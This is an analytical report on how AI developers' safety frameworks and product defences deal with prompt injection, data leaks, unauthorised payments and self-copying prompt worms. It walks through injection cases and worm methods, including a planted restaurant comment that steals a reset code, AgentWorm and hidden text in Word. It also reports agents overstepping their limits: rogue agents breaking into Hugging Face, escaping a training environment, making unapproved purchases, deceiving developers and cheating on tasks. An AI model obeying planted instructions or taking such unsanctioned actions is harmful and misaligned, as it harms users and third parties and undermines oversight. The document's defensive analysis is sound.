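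Resistance to prompt injection is a matter of how reliably the model behaves as it should. Suppose an agent ignores 99% of planted instructions. If it reads 100 pages that each contain one, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it obeys at least one instruction is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a million users' agents each read one such page, the expected number of successful attacks is 10,000.

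The damage then depends on what those agents can reach. A rough formula for the expected loss is:

expected loss = hostile pages read × share of attacks that succeed × average loss per success

Only the middle factor depends mainly on the model, and it also depends on the product's other defences and the attacker's skill. The first factor depends on how people use the product and how many attackers are interested in it. The last depends on what users have connected to the product, such as a shopping list or a bank account.

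Prompt injection is hard to express as a capability threshold. Every current agent can follow instructions hidden in a web page, so a threshold based on that ability would not separate safe products from dangerous ones. A useful threshold would have to set a maximum failure rate for a stated set of attacks and level of access.

The risks the frameworks track and the risks from unreliability can also move in opposite directions. A new model may be better at finding software flaws, which brings it closer to OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, and also better at ignoring crude prompt injections, which makes it a safer assistant. A weak model that acts on whatever it reads can be far from every threshold and still be a terrible choice for managing a mailbox.

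OpenAI widens this difference by testing versions of its models that almost never refuse. Like refusals, an agent's resistance to planted instructions comes largely from training. Testers who deliberately remove a model's caution can't use the same test to learn how cautious the released version will be.

None of this means that a framework cannot deal with reliability. OpenAI's already does so at a later stage, when a model has crossed a threshold and the company has to show that its safeguards work. For each safeguard, OpenAI must identify a way to measure its effectiveness and set a level that it has to reach. The framework's examples of what a developer might try to prove include several properties that would help with ordinary agent hazards:

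- the model consistently follows the instructions of its user or developer, even vague ones;
- people or other AI systems detect harmful actions and prevent the model from carrying them out;
- the model cannot cause the harm because it lacks the necessary permissions or output channels.

An agent with all three properties would be much less likely to send a bank statement to a stranger. But the framework requires OpenAI to demonstrate them only in connection with a severe harm, once a model has reached the relevant capability level. Methods for setting a reliability standard exist, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to use them to prevent leaks from a user's mailbox.

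The Hugging Face episode exposed another weakness of making safeguards depend on capability. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke in because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer chooses safeguards based on a model's estimated capability, an estimate that is too low can leave the model without the safeguard that would have revealed the error.

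Constantin reports that OpenAI has since made its new monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as a model called Sol. OpenAI also applies the monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to computing costs. Sol's level is another capability trigger, but the rule for Astra also depends on whether the model can act.

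The research categories in OpenAI's framework go a little further towards reliability. Two of them, "sandbagging" (deliberately doing worse in a safety test) and "undermining safeguards", cover a model's propensity (what it tends to do) as well as its ability. But both concern a model that works against its developers, so they don't cover an agent that is fooled by a fraudulent email.

Long-range autonomy, another research category, includes the ability to carry out "successful social engineering attacks". The concern there is that a model might deceive people, rather than be deceived by them as in most prompt injections.

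### Why a new agent can pass the assessment

Launching an agent can lead to a new assessment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Section 3.2 applies whenever a launch or update might plausibly bring a system to a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report covers the risks at that level. OpenAI's examples include an agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI staff will use it, and significant new features for an existing model, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

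Suppose OpenAI gives an existing model access to users' payment accounts. This new feature creates new ways to lose money, but under section 3.2 the company has to consider whether it could bring the model to a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If payment access doesn't plausibly do that, the framework requires no new assessment. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

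Even if the launch triggers an assessment, that assessment covers the same tracked categories. OpenAI runs automated tests for them and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more research. If the test results stayed below their warning levels, the group may recommend no further action. An agent can therefore go through the whole procedure without anyone testing whether a stranger's email can make it send money.

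In OpenAI's own example of a test, the company assesses whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon partly by measuring how well it can use tools to order precursor materials on the internet. The framework therefore covers purchases by an AI system, but the concern is that the system will make them competently. An agent that tried to order a dangerous ingredient and bought the wrong product by mistake would be less alarming under this test.

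OpenAI's framework can still cover overreach when the agent uses a tracked capability, such as hacking into another company's computers to get past an obstacle. It does not cover an agent that overreaches by using a saved credit card. For models that reach the High cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, before large-scale use inside the company.

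### The Frontier Governance Framework and unauthorised payments

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as the "foundation" for its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document adds to the five criteria without replacing them.

The newer framework has four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control comes closest to ordinary agent hazards. It covers risks from being unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", including cases where the model evades a user's controls. It also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

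Whether an unauthorised payment fits this wording depends on how it happened. An assistant who orders the wrong cartridge has made a mistake that nobody would call theft. Operator came closer to theft when it bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, who had asked only about prices. A human shopper who did that with a saved card might be careless or dishonest, and the law usually treats only a dishonest one as a thief. OpenAI does not explain how to apply that distinction to software.

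The wording fits a payment caused by prompt injection even less well, although the loss may be larger. An agent that follows a planted order is like a bank clerk whom a fraudster deceives into sending money. The fraudster is the thief, and it is doubtful whether the agent's conduct is "autonomous" at all. The clearest fit would be an agent that charged a card after its user had expressly told it not to, which could reasonably count both as conduct resembling theft and as evasion of the user's controls.

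Such a payment might still be too small to qualify. OpenAI addresses these categories as systemic risks, which it defines as including foreseeable and material risks of severe harm. The highest estimate of the loss from the Grok wallet, $200,000, is one five-thousandth of $1 billion. OpenAI's definition uses the word "includes", so the figures may not be an absolute minimum, but nothing in the document suggests that a $31 grocery bill would qualify. It is also unclear whether thefts from many users through one flaw would count as a single incident.

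An unauthorised payment could therefore fit the description of loss of control, but an ordinary one would almost certainly not count as a severe risk under the framework. This matters because OpenAI must add further safeguards before deploying a model if it finds that the model's remaining systemic risk is above an acceptable level.

The tests for loss of control would probably miss the payment anyway. OpenAI defines the category partly by whether people can "reliably" direct a model, which sounds like a measure of how often it follows instructions. But the three levels it uses to assess the risk mostly describe ability:

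| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | It completes complex tasks with several steps but falls short of expert humans, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| Tier 2 | It has roughly the impact of an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests |
| Tier 3 | It outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can evade human control without reliable detection |

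A model could stay at Tier 1 and still regularly misunderstand what its user has allowed. OpenAI says the tiers account for a model's potential for "unsanctioned or unauthorized action", the most direct reference to overreach in either of its frameworks. But none of its examples involves a payment or message the user did not approve. Except for the parts on AI self-improvement, OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and expects they may change substantially.

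The document covers data leaks separately, in its section on security, where OpenAI commits to protecting customer data from unauthorised access and disclosure. That could cover some leaks through an agent, especially when the data leaves from OpenAI's own servers, as it did in ShadowLeak. But most of the specific measures OpenAI lists concern the theft of unreleased models and dishonest or careless employees. They include background checks, encryption and limits on access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI does not list a test of whether an agent will put a customer's address into a link.

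OpenAI also has an incident response plan that covers more than the four categories. A user's complaint or a journalist's call can start an investigation, so a serious agent failure might receive attention after it happened even if no framework test had covered it.

### How other developers draw the line

Other developers limit their frameworks in similar ways. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the combined area of AI research and misalignment. To set its main thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", Google DeepMind works out how a model could cause severe harm and identifies the minimum set of capabilities the model would need to do so.

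The company considers a model that reaches none of its framework's levels an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, because such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the dangers the framework covers. This reasoning is sensible for biological weapons, which require rare knowledge, but it would make little sense for prompt injection, where a model can leak an address just by opening a link.

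Google DeepMind defines misuse as harm that "threat actors" cause with a model's critical capabilities. Someone who plants instructions in an email for an agent to follow could be a threat actor in the ordinary sense, but the agent's ability to search a mailbox is not a critical capability. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind leaves other risks to practices outside its framework, in this case Google's general safety practices. Google DeepMind (2025) says it sharpened its critical capability levels to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance.

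Google DeepMind's rule for repeating an assessment is narrower than OpenAI's in one respect. After a model's first release, it reassesses a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Connecting an unchanged model to a mailbox would not obviously meet that test, whereas OpenAI's rule expressly mentions significant new features. Google DeepMind does consider a model's "affordances", roughly what the model's situation allows it to do, when it first looks for possible risks.

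In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that arise below its critical thresholds. One of them, for misalignment, covers a model's stealth and situational awareness. In deciding whether to accept a model, the company may consider whether it has the propensities that would make it dangerous, but only after the model has reached this level of ability.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new levels but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability. Lower thresholds help only with the risks a developer has chosen to measure.

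Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. Its thresholds include producing chemical and biological weapons and accelerating AI research. The policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026) runs from the first version in 2023 to version 3.3 in May 2026, and none of the changes it describes adds prompt injection or unauthorised purchases as a category. In 2024 the company published detailed plans for detecting jailbreaks, but they were meant to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities, especially for weapons.

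Anthropic has, however, examined a model's behaviour without first finding that the model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and too subjective. Reaching the threshold would have required a written case on the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. An agent developer could likewise report on prompt injection without waiting for a threshold, although a model following an attacker's instructions is a different danger from a model committing sabotage in pursuit of its own goals.

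Under version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic also remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. The company could therefore hold back an agent because it leaked too much data, but it has not committed to doing so.

| Framework | Main categories | Level of harm | Closest approach to agent hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Long-range autonomy, as a subject for research |
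| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | Autonomous conduct resembling theft or extortion; unauthorised action |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Severe harm, with lower levels for significant harm in some areas | A model's propensities, in decisions about misalignment |
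| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2026 | Includes chemical and biological weapons and AI research | Catastrophic risk | Reports on the risk of sabotage |

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also have frameworks. METR compared twelve such policies and identified capability thresholds as a common element. It defines these thresholds as the points at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. To the extent that a company relies on them, it faces the same difficulty with prompt injection, because the attack exploits a model's ordinary abilities.

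Cohere's framework is an exception because it includes a category for insecure code. A model that writes code with security holes may have no dangerous skill, and the harm comes from doing ordinary work badly. This is much closer to an agent leaking a user's address than to a model designing a weapon, so a developer can include a product's everyday failures in a frontier framework.

OpenAI has also started to treat data exfiltration as part of its work on frontier risk, though outside the tracked categories. In November 2026 the company described how it protects models during research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that account, the main concerns during internal use include models that leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. Employees can give these models access to the internet, Slack and the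 company's code, so they face much the same hazard as a customer who connects an agent to Gmail.

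## Whether many small harms could add up to a severe one

An agent that loses one customer's money does damage far below the level at which OpenAI's frameworks apply. But the same model may serve hundreds of millions of people, so the case for excluding such losses depends on their being independent of one another. An attack that worked on many accounts at once could be severe even if no single victim lost much. A single failure by an agent with enough authority could also be severe.

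### The arithmetic of the two bars

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets the lower of the company's two thresholds for severe harm, at $1 billion. One million accounts losing $1,000 each would reach it. The Preparedness Framework sets the higher threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars. If that means at least $200 billion, an attacker would have to take about $167 from each of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026.

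These sums are illustrations rather than forecasts, and the second overestimates how many people an attacker could rob, because many of those users have never given an agent access to money. In Menlo's survey, 20% of consumers had connected an agent to a financial account. If that held for OpenAI's users, an attacker could rob 240 million accounts and would have to take about $833 from each to reach the same total. Ordinary mistakes add up even more slowly. It would take about 32 million unwanted grocery orders like Geoffrey Fowler's to cost $1 billion.

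The number of attempts required is less of an obstacle. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026. At that rate, an attacker would need about 26 million attempts for a million successes. A real campaign would probably need many more, since most hijacked agents would not have access to $1,000.

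It is harder to say whether such a campaign would count. OpenAI includes in its lower bar only losses "arising from a single incident", and does not say how long an incident can last or how many victims it can have. If a fraudster uses one flaw to steal from a million accounts over six weeks, the shared perpetrator and cause are a good reason to treat the thefts as one incident. That reason is weaker if the fraudster has to find a new flaw after each repair.

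OpenAI calls the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 an incident, in the singular, although investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. In OpenAI's usage, then, a few days of connected activity can be one incident. It is unclear from the framework whether six weeks of activity could be too.

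The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm does not require a single incident, but a slow fraud might fail another of its criteria, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Victims would discover their losses over weeks, and banks could remedy some of them. A mass leak would be irremediable, but both thresholds are measured only in casualties and money, and it is unclear how to put a dollar value on the exposure of a million private mailboxes.

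### Why losses might arrive together

The average loss is a poor guide to the worst case. Suppose a million agents each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year, and if the failures are independent, the total will almost always fall within a few hundred thousand dollars of that. If instead all the agents share one flaw, and there is a 1% chance per year that someone exploits it against all of them, the expected loss is still $10 million, but the agents lose $1 billion in a year when that happens and nothing in other years.

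Agents share flaws, partly because many products use the same few models. Microsoft's Copilot for Word, for example, runs on an OpenAI model, so a weakness in OpenAI's model can become a weakness in Microsoft's word processor. Attacks can also work on several models at once. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of delivering a malicious instruction to agents built on five different models. The most effective, an add-on from a community marketplace, succeeded in 82% of trials overall and got past the safety reasoning of all five models. The success of the other two methods varied widely between models, which offers some protection because an attack that works on one product may fail on another.

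The attacker can also choose when to attack. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, the security writer Miessler imagines a group that spends months collecting email addresses, web forms and messaging accounts, then waits until enough people have connected agents to them. The scenario is speculative and assumes that freely available models will soon match the best models of mid-2026.

Such models could matter because AI is already good at finding injections. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red also changed prices and cancelled other customers' orders on a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. OpenAI's scenarios included fraudulent payment instructions and disabling two-factor authentication (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI doesn't share GPT-Red,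 but a criminal group could try to build something similar.

### Prompts that copy themselves

An injection can spread further if it includes an instruction to copy it into whatever the agent writes next. The recipient's agent then reads the copy, and the process can repeat without further action by the attacker. Security researchers call a program that spreads this way a worm.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated the idea with prompts in 2024, naming their worm Morris II after the program that disrupted the internet in 1988. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* explains that the prompts made a model repeat its input as its output, so that it sent a malicious message on to someone else. According to Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, they tested the worm in a laboratory with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the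 open model LLaVA. Their targets were simple email assistants that retrieved stored messages, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the infection ended once an assistant stopped retrieving the poisoned message.

In 2025 Radware, which had also found ShadowLeak, showed that a malicious email could spread further through ChatGPT's connection to a mailbox, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December.

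Zhang and colleagues built a worm, AgentWorm, that attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations. The worm made an agent save malicious instructions in its configuration file, reload them each time it started, and pass them on in shared chat channels. In 2,250 trials on an isolated network, the attack succeeded 63% of the time and spread through chains of up to five agents. Chains tended to break when a model paraphrased the instructions and lost part of their meaning. An adapted version infected a second, independently written agent at similar rates.

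Whether a worm grows or dies out depends on a simple product:

new infections per infected agent = other agents reached × share that obey

If each infected agent passes the message to only one other, the worm dies out, infecting fewer than three agents on average, including the first, at a 63% success rate. At 3.8%, it would still grow if each infected agent sent the message to at least 27 others, which could happen through a department's mailing list. These rates come from different tests, and the calculation assumes that every recipient uses an agent that reads the message. Many recipients currently read their own mail, which slows any such worm considerably.

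*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spread between different makers' agent software through files the agents saved and later reread. It finds that letting an agent read a file can be more dangerous than letting it write one. In traditional security, writing is usually the greater concern, but anything a language model reads may act as a command.

The data scientist Håkon Måløy showed that a worm could also spread through ordinary office work. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that in his demonstration, hidden text in a Word document made Copilot halve the financial figures in a new report and copy the hidden text into it. The new report could then infect others, even after someone deleted the original document. Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft in March 2026. He got past the first fix by rewording the hidden text.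 The second fix was an upgrade to a newer OpenAI model, which he got past within a day in July.

OpenAI found the same behaviour in its own models in June 2026 and published the finding in September. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red produced injections that made an agent do something harmful, such as deleting a folder of reports, and then copy the injection into an email, file or workplace message. OpenAI's examples show one agent making a copy, not a chain of infected agents, and the company saw no effects outside simulations. It has since begun training models to resist copying such text.

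All of these worms spread in demonstrations, and no outbreak among real users has been reported. The attack on Cline was real, but it spread through a software update, not through prompts that copied themselves. A closer parallel to the laboratory worms occurred on the public internet during a British government test. The Next Web reports that one agent left instructions for other agents, and later ones, including an OpenAI model, found and used them. No criminal had planned this, and the agents were all taking the same test.

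Contact between agents does not seem to be enough alone to spread bad behaviour. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) monitored OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that the interaction may not make them less safe. This finding is mildly reassuring about everyday exposure, but the study did not test an attack designed to spread.

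Unlike prompt worms, which deceive people's agents, a worm built at the University of Toronto used a language model to break into computers. It spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines on a test network in seven days, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). Only 44% of its individual attempts succeeded, but many copies were trying in parallel. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, expects real networks to be harder to spread through because their configurations vary and security tools interfere. Prompt worms would face some of the same obstacles.

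### One agent with too much authority

A severe loss can involve only a few accounts. An agent that pays a company's suppliers could lose $1 million in one transfer, as much as a thousand consumers losing $1,000 each. In a hospital, an agent that altered a shared table of drug doses could harm patients on every ward that used it. An agent that controlled equipment at a power or water company could affect a whole city. All three examples are hypothetical, but the last two show how an ordinary prompt injection or error could approach the threshold of 50 deaths, which bad purchases would not do in any number.

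Business agents already have access to other people's data. Cross describes three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce that let an attacker hijack an agent through a sales enquiry form and steal customer records. Salesforce had fixed all three by 19 August 2026.

False information is another danger at this level. According to iTnews, Måløy also found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Outlook assistant falsely report that an organisation was under cyberattack. An employee who believed the report might shut down working systems that the agent itself had no permission to touch.

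In this kind of case, the customer has more influence over the severity than the developer does, because the developer cannot tell from testing the model alone how much damage it could do with permissions the customer grants later.

### Harm to outsiders in 2026

People and organisations can be harmed by an agent they never chose to use, as incidents involving developers' own agents showed in 2026. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident occurred during cybersecurity evaluations of several models running with reduced safeguards, and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. About 700 agents allegedly took part. Hugging Face reported that they accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the tests, and that other customers' models and data were unaffected.

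Another case involved health data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleges that its models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The blogger Zvi, in *What Also Happened*, identifies this as data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. He also quotes OpenAI as saying it had notified dozens of third parties whose security its models may have bypassed or whose services the models had affected.

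Bonta says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that every major AI laboratory had identified misalignment as a challenge.

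Other developers' models have behaved similarly. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its test 122 times, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. The Next Web reports that 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to deceive real software developers.

Most of these cases arose in testing or training, not in customers' use. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* attributes much of the trouble to operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and to tasks so difficult that the agents looked for ways to cheat. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same, but better evidence that agents' misbehaviour can be correlated, since hundreds of agents joined in one break-in. They also show that an organisation that has not noticed an intrusion depends on the developer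 to investigate and tell it.

### What could stop the losses from adding up

The argument against treating small losses as a potential catastrophe is that something would probably interrupt them. A bank might refuse unusual payments, cap daily transfers or freeze the accounts receiving the money. In the example of a million thefts of $1,000, controls that stopped 90% of the payments would reduce the loss from $1 billion to $100 million. A thief would also need somewhere to collect a million payments without attracting attention.

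If a bank refunds a customer but cannot recover the money from the thief, the bank bears the loss and the total loss stays the same. Only blocking or recovering payments keeps the total down.

Relying on one model also has an advantage, because a developer that runs its own product can repair it for every user at once. OpenAI describes a "rapid response loop" of this kind for its Atlas browser. But some repairs have been slow. ShadowLeak remained open for more than six weeks after Radware reported it, and Måløy's Word attack still worked after more than four months. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected an agent's escape from a training environment within minutes on 20 September 2026, but the training run continued for another two hours.

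Agents that people run themselves are harder to protect. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped AgentWorm completely, but none of the deployments they observed had the necessary controls switched on.

The known financial losses are far below both thresholds. Even the misread cryptocurrency transfer was only one four-thousandth of the lower one. But companies may have kept larger losses private, and a single mistaken transfer is a poor guide to what a coordinated attack on many accounts would cost.

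## How product mitigations work and where they fail

A user asks an agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and to check her calendar and recent emails for a suitable date. While comparing restaurants, the agent reads a website comment in which a stranger has left instructions to fetch a password reset code from her Gmail account and send it to another site. If the agent follows them, the stranger could take over one of her accounts.

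The example comes from *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for a product it launched in July 2025 and had withdrawn by September 2026. The product's test results no longer describe a current product, but they still help explain how such defences work, because OpenAI listed each layer in the system card and gave figures for some of them.

### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Training should lead the model to treat the stranger's comment as information about a restaurant and carry on planning the dinner. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reports in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that some companies use reinforcement learning to teach the model to prioritize security in its reasoning. Some also teach it whose instructions take precedence when they conflict.

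OpenAI published these results for ChatGPT agent and for two versions of Operator. A dash means that the company gave no figure.

| Test, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores planted instructions, text browser, synthetic examples | 99.5% | – | – |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Resists leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
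| Resists fetching data and then leaking it | 67% | 75% | 58% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 98% | 92% |
| Asks the user before a relevant action | 91.0% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Asks the user before a critical action | 99.9–100% | – | – |

The attack on the dinner planner belongs in the fourth row because the agent has to retrieve the reset code. The model obeyed about a third of such attacks. The 99.5% in the first row is much less informative because OpenAI generated those examples artificially, whereas it based the visual browser tests on scenarios that people found while trying to break the product.

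OpenAI ran the injection tests on the model alone, and the card contains no equivalent figure for the whole system. The results therefore show that some injections got past the model, which is the first layer of defense, but not how many the other layers would stop.

Models are also trained to refuse some user requests. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT agent to refuse tasks such as transferring money between accounts, but it failed to do so in 11% of tests, compared with 2% for the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI's system card contains no explanation for the worse result. Because the newer model was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions, a single "safety" score would have hidden this decline.

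Later models have done better in some settings. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in one set of tests, though attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

### Monitors and filters

A monitor is separate software, often another AI model, that checks for signs of an attack. An input filter would check the restaurant comment before or while the agent reads it. An output monitor would check the agent's next step, a search of Gmail for a reset code, which is suspicious in a task about dinner. The Frontier Model Forum also describes classifiers that examine the model's internal activity, and techniques that alter outside text to make its source clearer to the model.

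OpenAI did not publish how many attacks ChatGPT agent's monitors caught or how often they stopped a harmless task.

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that filters on incoming text, sometimes called AI firewalls, do not usually catch fully developed attacks that use social engineering. These attacks resemble ordinary office work.

Multiplying the layers' success rates together is risky because the layers may fail on the same attacks. If the model follows 33% of attacks and a monitor catches 90% of those, 3.3% succeed. But an email that looks like a routine request may get past both the model and the monitor for the same reason. If the monitor catches only half of the attacks that get past the model, 16.5% succeed, even if its catch rate across all attacks is far higher.

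Monitors can also look for errors and overreach. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for agents that may have misinterpreted their user's instructions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the system may pause or stop the conversation so the user can decide what to do. A monitor like this might have stopped Operator from buying Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, which an injection filter would not have caught because no injection was involved.

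### Asking the user

A confirmation request shows the user a proposed action before the agent carries it out. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before finalising actions that affect the world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The user could then correct a mistake or refuse.

OpenAI measured "confirmation recall", the share of cases requiring user confirmation in which the agent asked for it. Overall recall was 91%, which the company called an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were faults in the test. For critical actions, it reported 100% for completing financial transactions and editing permissions, and 99.9% for sending high-stakes messages.

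These results are impressive, but OpenAI placed them in the part of the card about the agent's own mistakes. They do not measure how often the agent would ask the user for confirmation after accepting a stranger's instructions. The model learned to ask through training, so an attack that misleads it about its task might also mislead it about whether to ask. Ordinary software that blocked every payment until the user clicked to approve it would not depend on the model's judgement.

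The dinner attack could also avoid the confirmation, because searching a mailbox doesn't count as buying or sending anything, and apparently neither does opening a web page. The ShadowLeak attack on Deep Research worked without a confirmation because the agent put the data in the address of a page it opened. OpenAI has since widened the rules. According to its *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app now requires confirmation for sharing personal information as well as for purchases. But the agent still has to recognise when opening a link would share that information.

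### Making the user watch

OpenAI required users to supervise ChatGPT agent on sensitive websites. When the agent used its visual browser while logged into an email or bank account, "Watch Mode" came on for the rest of the task. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Watch Mode only checked whether the user was present, so it did not depend on recognising an attack.

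That makes the rule hard for an attacker to bypass with written instructions, but it protects the user only if she notices the problem. She might well stop an agent that searches for "reset code" while looking for a restaurant, but she is less likely to notice one wrong address among dozens of pages. OpenAI also described Watch Mode only for the visual browser, so an agent that read Gmail through a connector would apparently not have triggered it.

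Supervision also takes up the user's time. According to OpenAI, tasks usually took between five and 30 minutes. A user who has to watch for half an hour may gain little by having the agent book a restaurant. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent in the Atlas browser paused for supervision on specific sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions.

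Atlas users could instead choose a logged-out mode, in which the agent could not access their online accounts without specific approval. This would have stopped the theft of the reset code even if the model had obeyed the comment and nobody had been watching. It would also have kept the agent from checking the user's email for a date.

### Limits on the network and memory

ChatGPT agent's terminal gave an attacker another possible way to send data out. At launch, OpenAI restricted the terminal to GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, and allowed these only for images, certain datasets and related information. The restriction blocked ordinary uploads but did not apply to the visual browser, which had to reach the open web to be useful.

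OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which stores information from earlier conversations, so that an attacker couldn't get at it. But the mailbox and any connected files remained available, so this would not have protected the dinner planner's reset code.

OpenAI gave only this reason for disabling memory, but doing so also protects against memory poisoning, which the Frontier Model Forum warns about. In this attack, someone plants false information that an agent saves and uses in later tasks. For example, a stranger's comment about a restaurant could affect a payment the agent makes the following week. An agent without memory does not keep the comment after the task ends.

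### Checking outgoing links

If the agent obeys the comment, it may try to deliver the reset code by opening a web address that contains it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the company thought a list of trusted websites was an inadequate defence because many trusted sites can forward a visitor to another site, and a strict list would interrupt users constantly.

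OpenAI checks the exact address an agent is about to open against an index of public web addresses, compiled by software with no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically. An address that the agent has built from someone's private data, following an attacker's instruction, is unlikely to be there. When an address is not in the index, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

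The check works even when the attack has completely deceived the model, because it depends on the address, not the model's reasons for opening it. OpenAI applies the same mechanism, called Safe Url, to searches and page visits in Deep Research. The company says most attacks it knows of fail before this check because the model refuses.

Some harmless links also trigger a warning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a search for a car in London. The link reveals to the car site where the user lives, but the user may be happy to share that. The system also requests confirmation of every link to websites that ask OpenAI not to catalogue them.

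The security blog Embrace The Red had reported the underlying problem to OpenAI in early 2023. According to its post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI added a first defence that December but left it out of its Mac and iPhone apps. Embrace The Red later found ways around the defence, and OpenAI strengthened it in about August 2025. The post calls the current version a significant improvement but says that small amounts of information can still leak, which matters for short secrets such as a reset code. It also says that each development team at OpenAI has to remember to use the defence in its own product.

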